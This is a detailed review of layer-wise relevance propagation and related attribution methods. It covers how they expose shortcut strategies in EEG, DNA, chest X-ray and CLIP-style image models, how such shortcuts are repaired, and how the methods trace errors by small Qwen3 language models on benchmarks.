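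The relevance maps showed that unsuccessful runs relied heavily on electrodes near the eyes, while successful runs relied on electrodes at the side of the head, toward the front. Across all 15 runs, the relevance of one of these side electrodes had a rank correlation of 0.83 with test accuracy.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the unsuccessful models had learned to detect eye movements toward the target. This explanation is incomplete, since the people in the test set saw the same targets, and detecting whether someone looked left or right should have worked on their data too. The models may have learned details specific to the people in the training data. A strategy that fails on the test set is also not strictly a Clever Hans strategy, because it doesn't give right answers.

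The successful models are the more interesting suspects. The side electrodes they relied on are closer to brain regions associated with eye movements than to those for the hand. To test this reliance, the team trained fresh models with different sets of electrodes, 20 times each:

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| Only the ten suspected electrodes | 63.5% |
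| All except the ten suspected electrodes | 58.4% |

The ten electrodes alone were almost as useful as the full set, and removing them caused a statistically significant drop in performance (p = 0.028). This is good evidence that the models benefit from signals at these electrodes, but it does not establish that the signals come from eye movements, because each electrode picks up activity from a wide area. New recordings with the instruction in the middle of the screen could test that, since participants would have no reason to look left or right.

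### A proposed sign of arousal

The same team also used LRP to look for something new in data from a virtual reality experiment. Participants watched scenes that ranged from ghastly to serene and continuously reported their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad. The models' task was to predict whether a person's arousal, or excitement, was above or below their own median.

The maps highlighted an electrode at the right rear of the head, where earlier studies had also found a link with arousal, and a cluster of central electrodes above the sensorimotor cortex, which is involved in preparing and carrying out movements. Participants used their thumbs to report both arousal and valence, or how positive they felt, but the central cluster did not appear in the maps for valence. This makes it less likely that the models simply detected thumb movements, so Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues propose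 that arousal may involve its own state of readiness to move.

The evidence for this hypothesis is still limited. The models' balanced accuracy was only about 55%, no better than that of an older linear method. Models trained from scratch did slightly better than fine-tuned ones, so pretraining does not seem to have helped. All 15 runs used the same eight test participants, so a pattern that recurred in every run could still be peculiar to a few people. The sign of the whole map also flipped between some runs, so the team compared absolute values. The maps therefore show which electrodes mattered but not whether they indicated high or low arousal.

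The comparison with valence does not rule out thumb movements either. If people moved their thumbs more when excited, the movement would reveal arousal but not valence. A better test would have participants keep still and report their arousal afterwards.

LRP may also not suit every EEG model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a concurrent study, used AttnLRP for four EEG foundation models but switched to gradient×input for two others because LRP did not produce clear maps for them.

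### DNABERT-2 and a convolutional network

Researchers can check explanations of DNA models against existing knowledge, because biologists have catalogued many motifs, the short sequence patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. In *Transforming Genomic Interpretability*, Consens, Papernot and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier variant of LRP to DNABERT, a transformer trained on DNA sequences. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) adapted AttnLRP to DNABERT-2 and compared the results with LRP explanations of convolutional networks, the usual models for DNA sequence tasks.

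The first task was to recognize human promoters, the regions where the reading of a gene begins. The second was to recognize enhancers, which regulate that reading, in fruit flies. The table includes the Gini index, which is 0 if relevance is spread evenly over a sequence and approaches 1 if it is all in one place:

| Task | Model | Test accuracy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, 251 letters | DNABERT-2 | 94% | 0.41 |
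| Promoters, 251 letters | Convolutional network | 84.6% | 0.51 |
| Enhancers, about 2,100 letters | DNABERT-2 | 78% | 0.64 |
| Enhancers, about 2,100 letters | Convolutional network | 77% | 0.50 |

DNABERT-2's explanations were thus more diffuse on the short sequences and more concentrated on the long ones.

DNABERT-2 reads tokens of several letters, while the convolutional networks read single letters, so comparing individual heatmaps required converting token relevance to letter relevance. If a token of four letters has a relevance of 2, one can give each letter 0.5, which preserves the total, or give each letter the full 2. The second option breaks conservation, but its heatmaps agreed better with those of the convolutional networks. Kurth and colleagues think that dividing the relevance dilutes the scores of the few letters that matter.

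A larger complication was that much of DNABERT-2's relevance went to two special tokens, one that represents the whole sequence and one that marks its end. The longer the sequence, the less relevance was left for the DNA itself. The researchers left out both tokens and rescaled the remaining relevance. The resulting heatmaps show how that relevance was distributed but no longer account for the model's whole output.

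For promoters, the two models' heatmaps were mostly moderately similar. For enhancers, the similarity was often close to zero, even though both models predicted the same class and were almost equally accurate. The models may have relied on different parts of the sequence, though explanations of long sequences are also noisier.

Masking the most relevant parts generally lowered DNABERT-2's score more than the convolutional network's. Kurth and colleagues conclude that the explanations are about equally faithful. However, the drops are hard to compare between models, because a larger drop can also mean that a model is more sensitive to damaged input.

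TF-MoDISco finds strategies across many heatmaps for DNA, much as SpRAy does for images. It collects highly relevant stretches from many sequences, groups similar ones and combines each group into a motif. Every motif it extracted from DNABERT-2's explanations matched one in JASPAR, a database of known motifs. For enhancers, both models had the same top motif, which has a known connection with enhancer repression.

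A match with a known motif makes a strategy plausible but does not rule out a shortcut. The promoter motifs were GC-boxes, stretches rich in the letters G and C. The promoters in this dataset are 62% G and C, compared with 48% for the other sequences. A model could therefore do well by estimating the share of G and C in a sequence, without recognizing any binding site. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the motifs could be spurious. One could test this by giving the model non-promoter sequences with the same share of G and C as the promoters.

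### Repairing shortcuts with little data

Once researchers have confirmed a shortcut, they can try to remove it from the model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five methods for repairing image classifiers under difficult conditions. In most of their datasets, they made an irrelevant cue match the class in 98% of cases. In one dataset, photographs of smiling people usually had a bold watermark, and photographs of other people usually had a faint one.

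A model that used only the watermark would be right 98% of the time. It would be 100% accurate on the two common groups, such as smiling people with a bold watermark, and 0% accurate on the two rare ones. Its average accuracy over the four groups would be 50%, so Delzer and Bender used this average as their main measure.

| Method | How it changes the model | Needs to know which images have the cue |
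|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | Trains it on added images in which only the cue has changed | No |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from its activations | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes sensitivity to the cue in further training | Yes |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Yes |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high error in training | Yes |

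P-ClArC first finds the direction in which activations change when the cue is present. It then sets every activation's value along that direction to a typical cue-free value. For example, if the second number in the activation vector (3, 4) represents the watermark, and its average without a bold watermark is 1, the vector becomes (3, 1). This works only if the cue's direction is separate from the directions of the useful features.

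CFKD starts by editing images until the model changes its answer. To change the answer to "smiling", the editing software may only darken the watermark. The person is still not smiling, so a teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, labels the edited image "not smiling". CFKD then adds it to the training data, which originally lacked such images.

Delzer and Bender found that CFKD improved the models most consistently, and that the three explanation-based methods generally did better than deep feature reweighting and group DRO. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The result also provides little evidence about LRP in particular, because CFKD uses edited images rather than heatmaps.

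The results for detection were less encouraging. Four of the five methods need to know which images contain the cue, and labeling them by hand is often impractical, so Delzer and Bender tested these methods with both the true labels and labels obtained from SpRAy. SpRAy struggled when the cue was complex or the rare groups were very small. Their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each rare group, and eight unusual heatmaps among the 400 in a class are easily mistaken for outliers. In another dataset, the irrelevant cue for hair color was the person's gender, which a model can infer from many parts of a face. The heatmaps then don't share a single spot the way they do when the cue is a watermark or a source tag.

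Such small groups also make the repair unreliable. Deep feature reweighting needs equal numbers of images from all four groups, so eight images in the smallest group allow a balanced training set of only 32. The researchers chose settings using validation sets with just two images from each rare group. Accuracy for such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average over the four groups by 12.5 percentage points. Earlier studies that reported good results for deep feature reweighting and group DRO had several hundred training images in their rare groups.

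## Explaining similarity in pretrained image representations

The repairs that Delzer and Bender compared all start from a finished classifier, which many foundation models don't include. These models turn an image into a vector, its representation, and leave the choice of task to whoever uses the vector later, so LRP has no class score to start from.

The vectors do provide a measure of similarity. Two images count as similar if the dot product of their vectors is large, and image search and clustering can work directly with this number. Linear classifiers depend on it as well. Kauffmann and colleagues write the output of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, on top of a representation φ as

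f(x) = Σ_i α_i ⟨φ(x), φ(x_i)⟩ + θ

Here x is the new image, the x_i are training images, ⟨ ⟩ is the dot product, and training sets the weights α_i and the constant θ. The output depends on the new image only through its similarity to the training images, which is how a classifier can inherit a flaw like PubMedCLIP's.

### How BiLRP divides a dot product

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to similarities and called the result BiLRP. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is a sum over the entries m of their vectors:

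y = Σ_m φ_m(x) φ_m(x′)

Ordinary LRP can explain each entry separately. If it conserves relevance, φ_m(x) is the sum of the relevances R_im of the first input's features i, and φ_m(x′) is the sum of the relevances R′_jm of the second input's features j. Multiplying out the two sums gives

y = Σ_i Σ_j (Σ_m R_im R′_jm)

The part in parentheses is the BiLRP score for feature i of the first input paired with feature j of the second. The scores for all pairs form a matrix. This matrix is the sum of one outer product for each entry of the vector, where an outer product is the table of every number in one list times every number in another.

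Take a representation with φ1 = x1 + x2 and φ2 = x2, and the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1). Their vectors are (3, 2) and (3, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. The basic rule gives:

| Entry | Relevance in first input | Relevance in second input | Outer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | [[2, 1], [4, 2]] |
| φ2 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | [[0, 0], [0, 2]] |
| Sum | | | [[2, 1], [4, 4]] |

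Each row of a matrix corresponds to a feature of the first input, and each column to a feature of the second. The four scores in the last matrix add up to 11. The 4 at the lower left pairs x2 in the first input with x1 in the second. These are different features, but φ1 depends on both. In the same way, a wheel in one corner of a photograph can match a wheel in a different corner of another.

Adding up each row gives 3 and 8, which form an ordinary heatmap for the first input. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for image transformers, computes such a heatmap from the cosine similarity between a photograph and its mirror image. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. HiLRP has to hold those lengths constant, because otherwise the relevance would sum to zero, as it does when gradient×input passes through a normalization layer. The heatmap shows which parts of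 one image mattered, but not which parts of the other they matched.

Eberle and colleagues arrived at the same scores from a second-order Taylor expansion, which leads to a rule for pairs of neurons:

R_jj′ = Σ_kk′ (z_jk z_j′k′ / Σ_jj′ z_jk z_j′k′) R_kk′

Here z_jk is what neuron j contributes to neuron k in the layer above, and the primes mark neurons processing the second input. Following pairs through every layer would take far too much memory. The team proved that separate LRP passes, one for each vector entry and each input, give the same result. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores add up exactly to the similarity.

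The last feature layer of VGG-16 yields 8,192 numbers for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, so one pair of images would require 16,384 passes. Eberle and colleagues reduced this to 200 passes by randomly projecting the vectors onto 100 dimensions. They also added up the scores within patches of 8 × 8 pixels. This still left 65,536 pairs of patches, so they drew lines between the two images only for the strong pairs.

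One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. A small network learned to count how many digits two six-digit sequences had in common, so an explanation should connect exactly the matching digits. The basic rule connected most of them correctly but added some spurious negative scores. A γ-rule with γ = 0.09 removed most of these. The test assumes that the correct explanation for the counting rule is also correct for a network that imitates it.

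BiLRP also has uses beyond photographs. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023) used it to check a similarity model for historical documents, and the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) mentions its use on text encoders. For models that compare an image with a caption, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and Fumagalli, 2025) proposes an alternative that, like BiLRP, scores feature interactions.

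### Similar for the wrong reason in VGG-16

Eberle and colleagues first applied the method to VGG-16. Many matches made sense, such as the eyes of two birds or the front parts of two aeroplanes, but others did not. In one pair of photographs that each showed a large animal, the similarity came from a small white calf off to the side.

They also examined invariance, the ability to represent an object in the same way after it has moved or turned. A common measure compares the similarity of neighboring video frames with the average similarity of all frames. By this measure, VGG-16's invariance rose from 2.3 in an early layer to 4.0 in the last feature layer. BiLRP showed that some of this invariance was spurious. In a clip of a soccer player taking a corner kick, much of the similarity came from the corner flag, which did not move. *Making ML models more transparent*, a summary from BIFOLD,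 the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes another case, in which an illustration and its rotated copy had similar vectors because of a small circle in the center, which looks the same after any rotation.

For pairs of faces, the explanations showed that similarity in the last feature layer depended on little more than the eyes or nose, while similarity in a middle layer depended on many parts of the face. The team therefore predicted that the last layer would be worse at telling people apart. On a dataset of 605 people, a classifier using the middle layer identified 62% of faces correctly, compared with 19% for one using the last layer.

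### Lettering on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to foundation models in a 2024 preprint, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. With it, they found that PubMedCLIP matched COVID-positive scans by their lettering. The analysis required only the foundation model and pairs of scans, not a trained classifier or any record of where the scans came from.

LRP heatmaps of the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP suggest how the lettering led to false alarms. In scans without COVID-19, marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against the disease. The NIH supplied 94% of the negative training images, and the marks on them look much alike. Negative scans from GitHub carry different marks, so they lack this evidence and are often misclassified as positive.

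The classifier's 40% false-positive rate on the GitHub scans represents only ten false alarms, because just 25 of the test set's 70 negative scans came from GitHub. With so few scans, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Kauffmann and colleagues also do not report testing the classifier with the lettering erased, so the evidence that the lettering caused the errors is weaker than the evidence for the source tag on horse photographs.

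The merged dataset made a shortcut possible. A classifier that recognized only a scan's source and labeled every GitHub scan positive would have reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test set, not far below the actual classifier's 88.6%. Models not based on CLIP have also failed on similar data. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study of COVID-19 classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, some of which were just as accurate when the lungs were covered. BiLRP's contribution was to show that lettering was already prominent in PubMedCLIP's representation before anyone trained a classifier on it.

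PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, it inherited its sensitivity to text from CLIP. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in WhyLesionCLIP, a skin-lesion model also built on a CLIP model. Writing a misleading label into the images lowered its accuracy by up to 22 percentage points.

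### Logos on trucks and people with fish

To see whether the problem extends beyond medicine, Kauffmann and colleagues examined three general image models, all with the ResNet-50 architecture:

- CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors.
- SimCLR takes two random crops of one image, changes their colors and blurs them, and learns to give them similar vectors while keeping different images apart.
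- Barlow Twins also matches altered crops of one image, but uses another technique to prevent all images from ending up with the same vector.

The comparison included a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. On each model, the team trained one linear classifier for ImageNet's eight truck classes and another for its 16 fish classes.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the trucks themselves. In photographs of people holding a fish, all three models responded to the person instead of the fish, with CLIP matching faces and the other two matching bodies.

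The team then changed the test images so that these cues no longer pointed to the right class. For trucks, they added a similar logo to every image. For fish, they kept only photographs with people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer favored some of them. The table also gives the accuracy for fish without people:

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
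|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing. Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and barely affected the other models. It also changed which mistakes CLIP's classifier made. In 43 of its 78 errors on the 400 altered images, it labeled another kind of truck as a garbage truck. For the other models, this mistake made up less than 15% of errors.

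The fish result is less clear. Kauffmann and colleagues emphasize the drop from all fish to fish with people, but every model also did worse on fish without people than on the full set. That can happen only if the classes are weighted differently across the sets, so part of the drop comes from the weighting. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on fish with people than on fish without them, while SimCLR's two figures are almost equal. SimCLR's mistakes still fit the proposed shortcut, since over 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors on photographs with people assigned the photograph to one of the six classes that most often include people, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

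### Pretraining method or pretraining data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts come more from the way a model learns than from the data. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and printed words or a recognizable face help it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to recognize two crops as parts of the same photograph. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops, so the model can succeed without representing the fish. A logo in a corner often falls outside a crop, which may be why these models did not rely on it.

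The differences between the models support this only in part. CLIP learned from 400 million images and captions from the web, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet photographs. CLIP's sensitivity to logos could therefore be due to its training method, its data or both.

A fairer comparison is between SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the network trained with labels, because all three were trained on ImageNet. On the same kind of photograph, the network trained with labels responded to the fish, while the other two responded to the person. The training method clearly made a difference, but the network trained with labels had an advantage on this task because its labels identified the fish in each picture.

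Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran the missing experiment for CLIP in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, keeping the method and changing the data. They searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with captions, for printed text. More than half of the images contained some, and in a third the caption repeated at least one of the printed words. They then removed all images with detectable text, kept 107 million of the better remaining pairs, and trained a CLIP model on these in the usual way.

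A model's sensitivity to text can be measured by the similarity between its vector for a picture of a printed word and its vector for the word itself. This similarity averaged 0.163 for the new model and 0.317 for the original CLIP. Another CLIP model, trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs, averaged 0.268, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the difference. With the same method, removing text from the training images greatly reduced the model's response to text.

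CLIP's training objective rewards any feature that an image shares with its caption, but printed words become such a feature only when captions repeat them. The data therefore matter more for CLIP's text shortcut than Kauffmann and colleagues suggest. There is a stronger case for blaming the training method for the shortcut involving people in fish photographs.

Pretraining can also protect against shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in images that also contained a shortcut. The network depended on the shortcut when it had not been pretrained, but depended more on the animals after pretraining on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats. This fits the fish result, where the problem was weak pretrained features for fish.

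Foundation models for pathology, which represent microscope images of tissue as vectors, share a problem that can affect the whole field. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible differences in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that the medical center was easier to predict from their vectors than the type of tissue or cancer. When a classifier built on the vectors confused two types of cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of the other type from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust.

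### Repairing the representation

A developer can correct a shortcut in each classifier or once in the foundation model. Kauffmann and colleagues argue for correcting the foundation model, because otherwise the correction has to be repeated for every new task. They tried this on CLIP's response to logos. In an early layer, they removed the feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image.

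| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks, logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five or ten maps eliminated almost the whole effect of the logo without lowering ordinary accuracy. Removing 20 lowered it by 3.8 points, presumably because some of those maps also detect other fine detail. The test covered one kind of logo and one task, and the team did not attempt a similar repair for fish. Faces and bodies have no small set of strokes or edges that one could remove so early in the network.

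Other evidence suggests that an early layer is not always the right place. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision models are spread across multiple layers. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer of several CLIP transformers to predict which word was printed on an image. The classifiers had little success in the first half of the layers, but their accuracy rose sharply after that.

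Hufe and colleagues therefore switched off some attention heads in the later layers. In these models, a special class token collects information from the image patches, and its final vector represents the image. The team ranked heads by how much of the class token's attention to the image went to patches with text. Going down the list, they switched off each head whose removal made the model more robust to misleading text, stopping before ordinary accuracy fell by a full percentage point. They removed at most 10% of the heads. On ImageNet photographs with a wrong label written on them, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. In one model, the top-ranked head also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in unaltered photographs, the kind of cue behind many Clever Hans strategies.

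This method needs labeled images to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find the heads largely without labels. They paste text onto unlabeled photographs and use gradients to measure how strongly the patches with text drive the features in each head. They also tested a version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong for the image at hand. These are averages over five CLIP models:

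| Repair | Ordinary photographs | Photographs with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, only when needed | 81.2% | 69.4% |

Both repairs protect only the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that many systems that answer questions about images also use the vectors of individual patches, so text in an image can still affect their answers.

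A repair to the foundation model also affects tasks for which the feature was useful. Lin and colleagues pretrained BLIP, another model for images and text, on images without text instead of a random selection. On ordinary photographs, it found the right picture for a caption slightly more often, with the rate rising from 48.9% to 50.0%. On images whose captions refer to printed text, the rate fell from 56.3% to 31.8%. Removing text features from a general model can therefore help users who want to recognize trucks but harm those who need to read street signs.

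In pathology the choice is easier, since hardly anyone needs to know which scanner produced an image. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained existing models further to reduce their sensitivity to stain and scanner differences. It measured the result with an index, described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), that reflects whether neighboring vectors share biological features or a medical center. The index rose for every model, by 0.05 to 0.37, and most ended near 0.9. On one dataset, however, vectors of the same biological class became slightly less well grouped in every model.

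### High frequencies in anomaly detection

Kauffmann and colleagues found a different shortcut in D2Neighbors, a simple model that detects faulty products by how far a photograph's pixels are from those of its nearest neighbors among faultless examples. To explain its scores, they used a virtual layer, which converts the image into frequencies and back again. The model's output stays the same, but LRP can stop between the two steps and assign relevance to coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). If two pixels differ from the nearest faultless image by 3 and 1, the squared distance is 10. The relevances of the pixels are 9 and 1, while those of the frequencies are 8 for the part of the difference that the pixels share and 2 for the part in which they differ. In five product categories where D2Neighbors did well, some of the relevance went to fine detail unrelated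 to any defect, such as the grain of wood or the bristles of a toothbrush. The team then replaced the crude method for shrinking the photographs with one that smooths out such noise. The share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The noise had been adding to every image's distance, so without it many faulty products were no longer far enough from the faultless examples to be detected. Blurring all images before training and testing raised the score to 0.93. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that uses features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 after the same change and reached 0.96 with blurring.

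## Explaining errors of language and multimodal models

Wrong answers are easier to notice than Clever Hans strategies, which produce right answers, but the same mistake can have different causes. A language model that breaks a rule in its instructions may have given the rule too little weight, given another part of the prompt too much, or followed a pattern learned in training regardless of the prompt. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) used AttnLRP to try to tell these causes apart in failures on standard benchmarks, whereas most earlier studies had used short or artificial prompts.

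### Why one word and not another

Explaining a single logit is often uninformative for text. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient×input assigned the highest score to "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When they explained the preference for "barking" over "crying", the highest score went to "dog". For "barking" over "walking", it went to "stop".

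Contrastive explanations were also tested on 12 grammatical patterns in which simple rules identify the word that decides between two continuations. The contrastive explanations generally identified that word better than explanations of a single logit, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the predicted word.

Tan and colleagues apply the same idea to errors. They explain the first wrong token's logit minus the logit of a token that would have made the answer correct. Positive relevance counts toward the error and negative relevance counts against it. If the two logits are 12 and 10, the difference of 2 might consist of 5 from one word and −3 from another.

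### Selecting the failures

The study used four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. In GAIA2, a model acts as an agent in simulated apps. MATH contains mathematics problems and EvalPlus programming tasks. All the failures came from small models in the open Qwen3 series:

| Benchmark | Model | Failures | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a usable token pair |
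|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

To find the first wrong token, the team asked four large language models to propose one, and people checked the cases where at least two proposals agreed. The alternative token usually came from the ten most likely candidates of the model that made the error. If none of these worked, the team looked at the candidates of a larger Qwen3 model or chose a token by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to lead to a correct answer. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which means that the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

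In 67% of IFEval failures and 68% of GAIA2 failures, the team found no single token that would have corrected the answer. The study therefore covers errors that can be traced to a single token and leaves out those that build up over many steps. Except on GAIA2, the team switched off reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

The number of cases behind the results is unclear. The percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases across the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but an appendix to the paper gives the total as 57.

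The choice of alternative token seems to matter only moderately. The team tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that contributed most to the error stayed the same.

### The missing weight of "commas"

One IFEval prompt is a request for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have negative relevance here, since it is part of the reason not to write one. Its relevance was not negative in the 0.6B model, but it was clearly negative in Qwen3-4B given the same text. Tan and colleagues call the smaller model's pattern underweighting a relevant token.

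The heatmap does not establish what went wrong in the smaller model. In a comparison of methods on the same prompt, the team reports that AttnLRP assigned more importance to "not allowed" and "commas" than the gradient did. Both observations can be true if the word "commas" made the model more likely to write a comma, because the prompt mentioned commas and the prohibition had little effect, which would be a different fault from ignoring the instruction.

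Models can also make the opposite error and give too much weight to an irrelevant token. An EvalPlus task asks for a function that returns the even digits between two numbers, a and b, which can come in either order. After "for num in range", the code should continue with "(min", but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "(a". Much of the relevance was on an earlier "(a" in the prompt, which contributed far less in Qwen3-8B.

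### Following relevance from layer to layer

A heatmap adds up a token's contributions over all routes through the network, while an attribution graph shows the routes separately. Each node is a hidden state, the residual stream's vector for one token after one block, and each edge shows how much relevance passed between two hidden states. In the two-input network, for example, x1 would have edges with weights of 2 and −2, which cancel in a heatmap.

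One backward pass gives the relevance of every node but not of the edges. To find the relevance of the edges into one hidden state, the method takes the dot product of that state's vector and its stored gradient, then starts a new backward pass from the result. Multiplying the new gradients by the activations in a lower layer shows how much of that state's relevance came from each token there.

A text of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 such passes for each pair of layers. Tan and colleagues reduce the number of passes by putting several copies of the text into one batch, each with a different hidden state to explain. This cut the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds for a text of 63 tokens, but only from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds for one of 1,508 tokens. The average GAIA2 input is eight times as long as the second text.

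The full graph has too many edges to read. Between each pair of layers, the team keeps the edges with the largest absolute relevance until they account for at least 85% of the total. Of edges with weights 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, it would keep the first three. It also drops every node without a path to the final prediction.

These graphs require no additional training, unlike those built from dictionary features. They also differ from the graphs in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which connect prompt and answer tokens to show how earlier generated words influence later ones.

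The clearest case for the graphs is a prompt that asked Qwen3-0.6B for two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and told it to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeated the request correctly and should then have opened its answer with "<<". Instead it wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, whose logit was 5.25 higher than that of "<<". The heatmap was inconclusive because "First" had large positive relevance, but "<<" and "brackets" also had substantial negative relevance.

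In the graph, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grows at a similar rate through the lower layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumps in magnitude from 6.7 to 14.0, drawing on words such as "brackets", and overtakes that of "First". But "First" then makes large contributions to the final position in layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" does so only in layers 22 and 24, and the total favors the error. So the model used the evidence for the right answer, but later layers outweighed it. Replacing the activations of "First" in layers 18, 20 and 23 would test whether they decide the outcome.

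### Reading heatmaps by hand

Two annotators sorted the cases by whether the heatmap explained the error, only the graph did, or neither did. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap explained most of the errors. Underweighting relevant tokens was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In 20 IFEval cases, it accounted for 70% of errors, overweighting for 5%, and both together for 25%.

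Many of the MATH errors remained unexplained even with the graph. Only explained cases have an error pattern to label, so in the first round of labeling the annotators compared patterns for 18 of 21 IFEval cases but only 5 of 16 MATH cases. In one problem, the model had to give the next digit of "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4". The correct value is about 1.415, but the model preferred 0 to 1. The fault probably lies in the arithmetic, so no neglected word in the prompt would explain it. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing such errors through single neurons, as studies of neuron circuits do, but leave this to later work.

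The labels depend heavily on judgement. Before discussing their criteria, the annotators agreed on whether the heatmap or graph explained an error in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. On the type of error pattern, they agreed in only 39% of IFEval cases, little better than guessing among three options. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% and 83% respectively, but the team doesn't report later figures for IFEval or MATH.

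Agreement also does not show that a label is correct. The annotators knew the right answer, so they knew which words should have mattered. "Underweighted" means that a word had less relevance than a person expected, so the label tests plausibility. A stricter study would mix in heatmaps from correct answers and ask annotators to identify the ones from wrong answers.

In the one test that does not depend on judgement, the team took 60 failures and masked the most relevant tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time with both versions of LRP, after an average of 1.7 tokens for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. With the gradient, it took an average of 3.7 tokens and failed in two cases.

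Both versions of LRP thus find tokens that the error depends on. But the test counts any change of the top token as a success, even if the new token is also wrong. It also provides little evidence about underweighting, the most common diagnosis, because it masks tokens that support the error. A simple test for underweighting is to remove "commas", which should leave the logit difference unchanged if the word has no influence on the choice.

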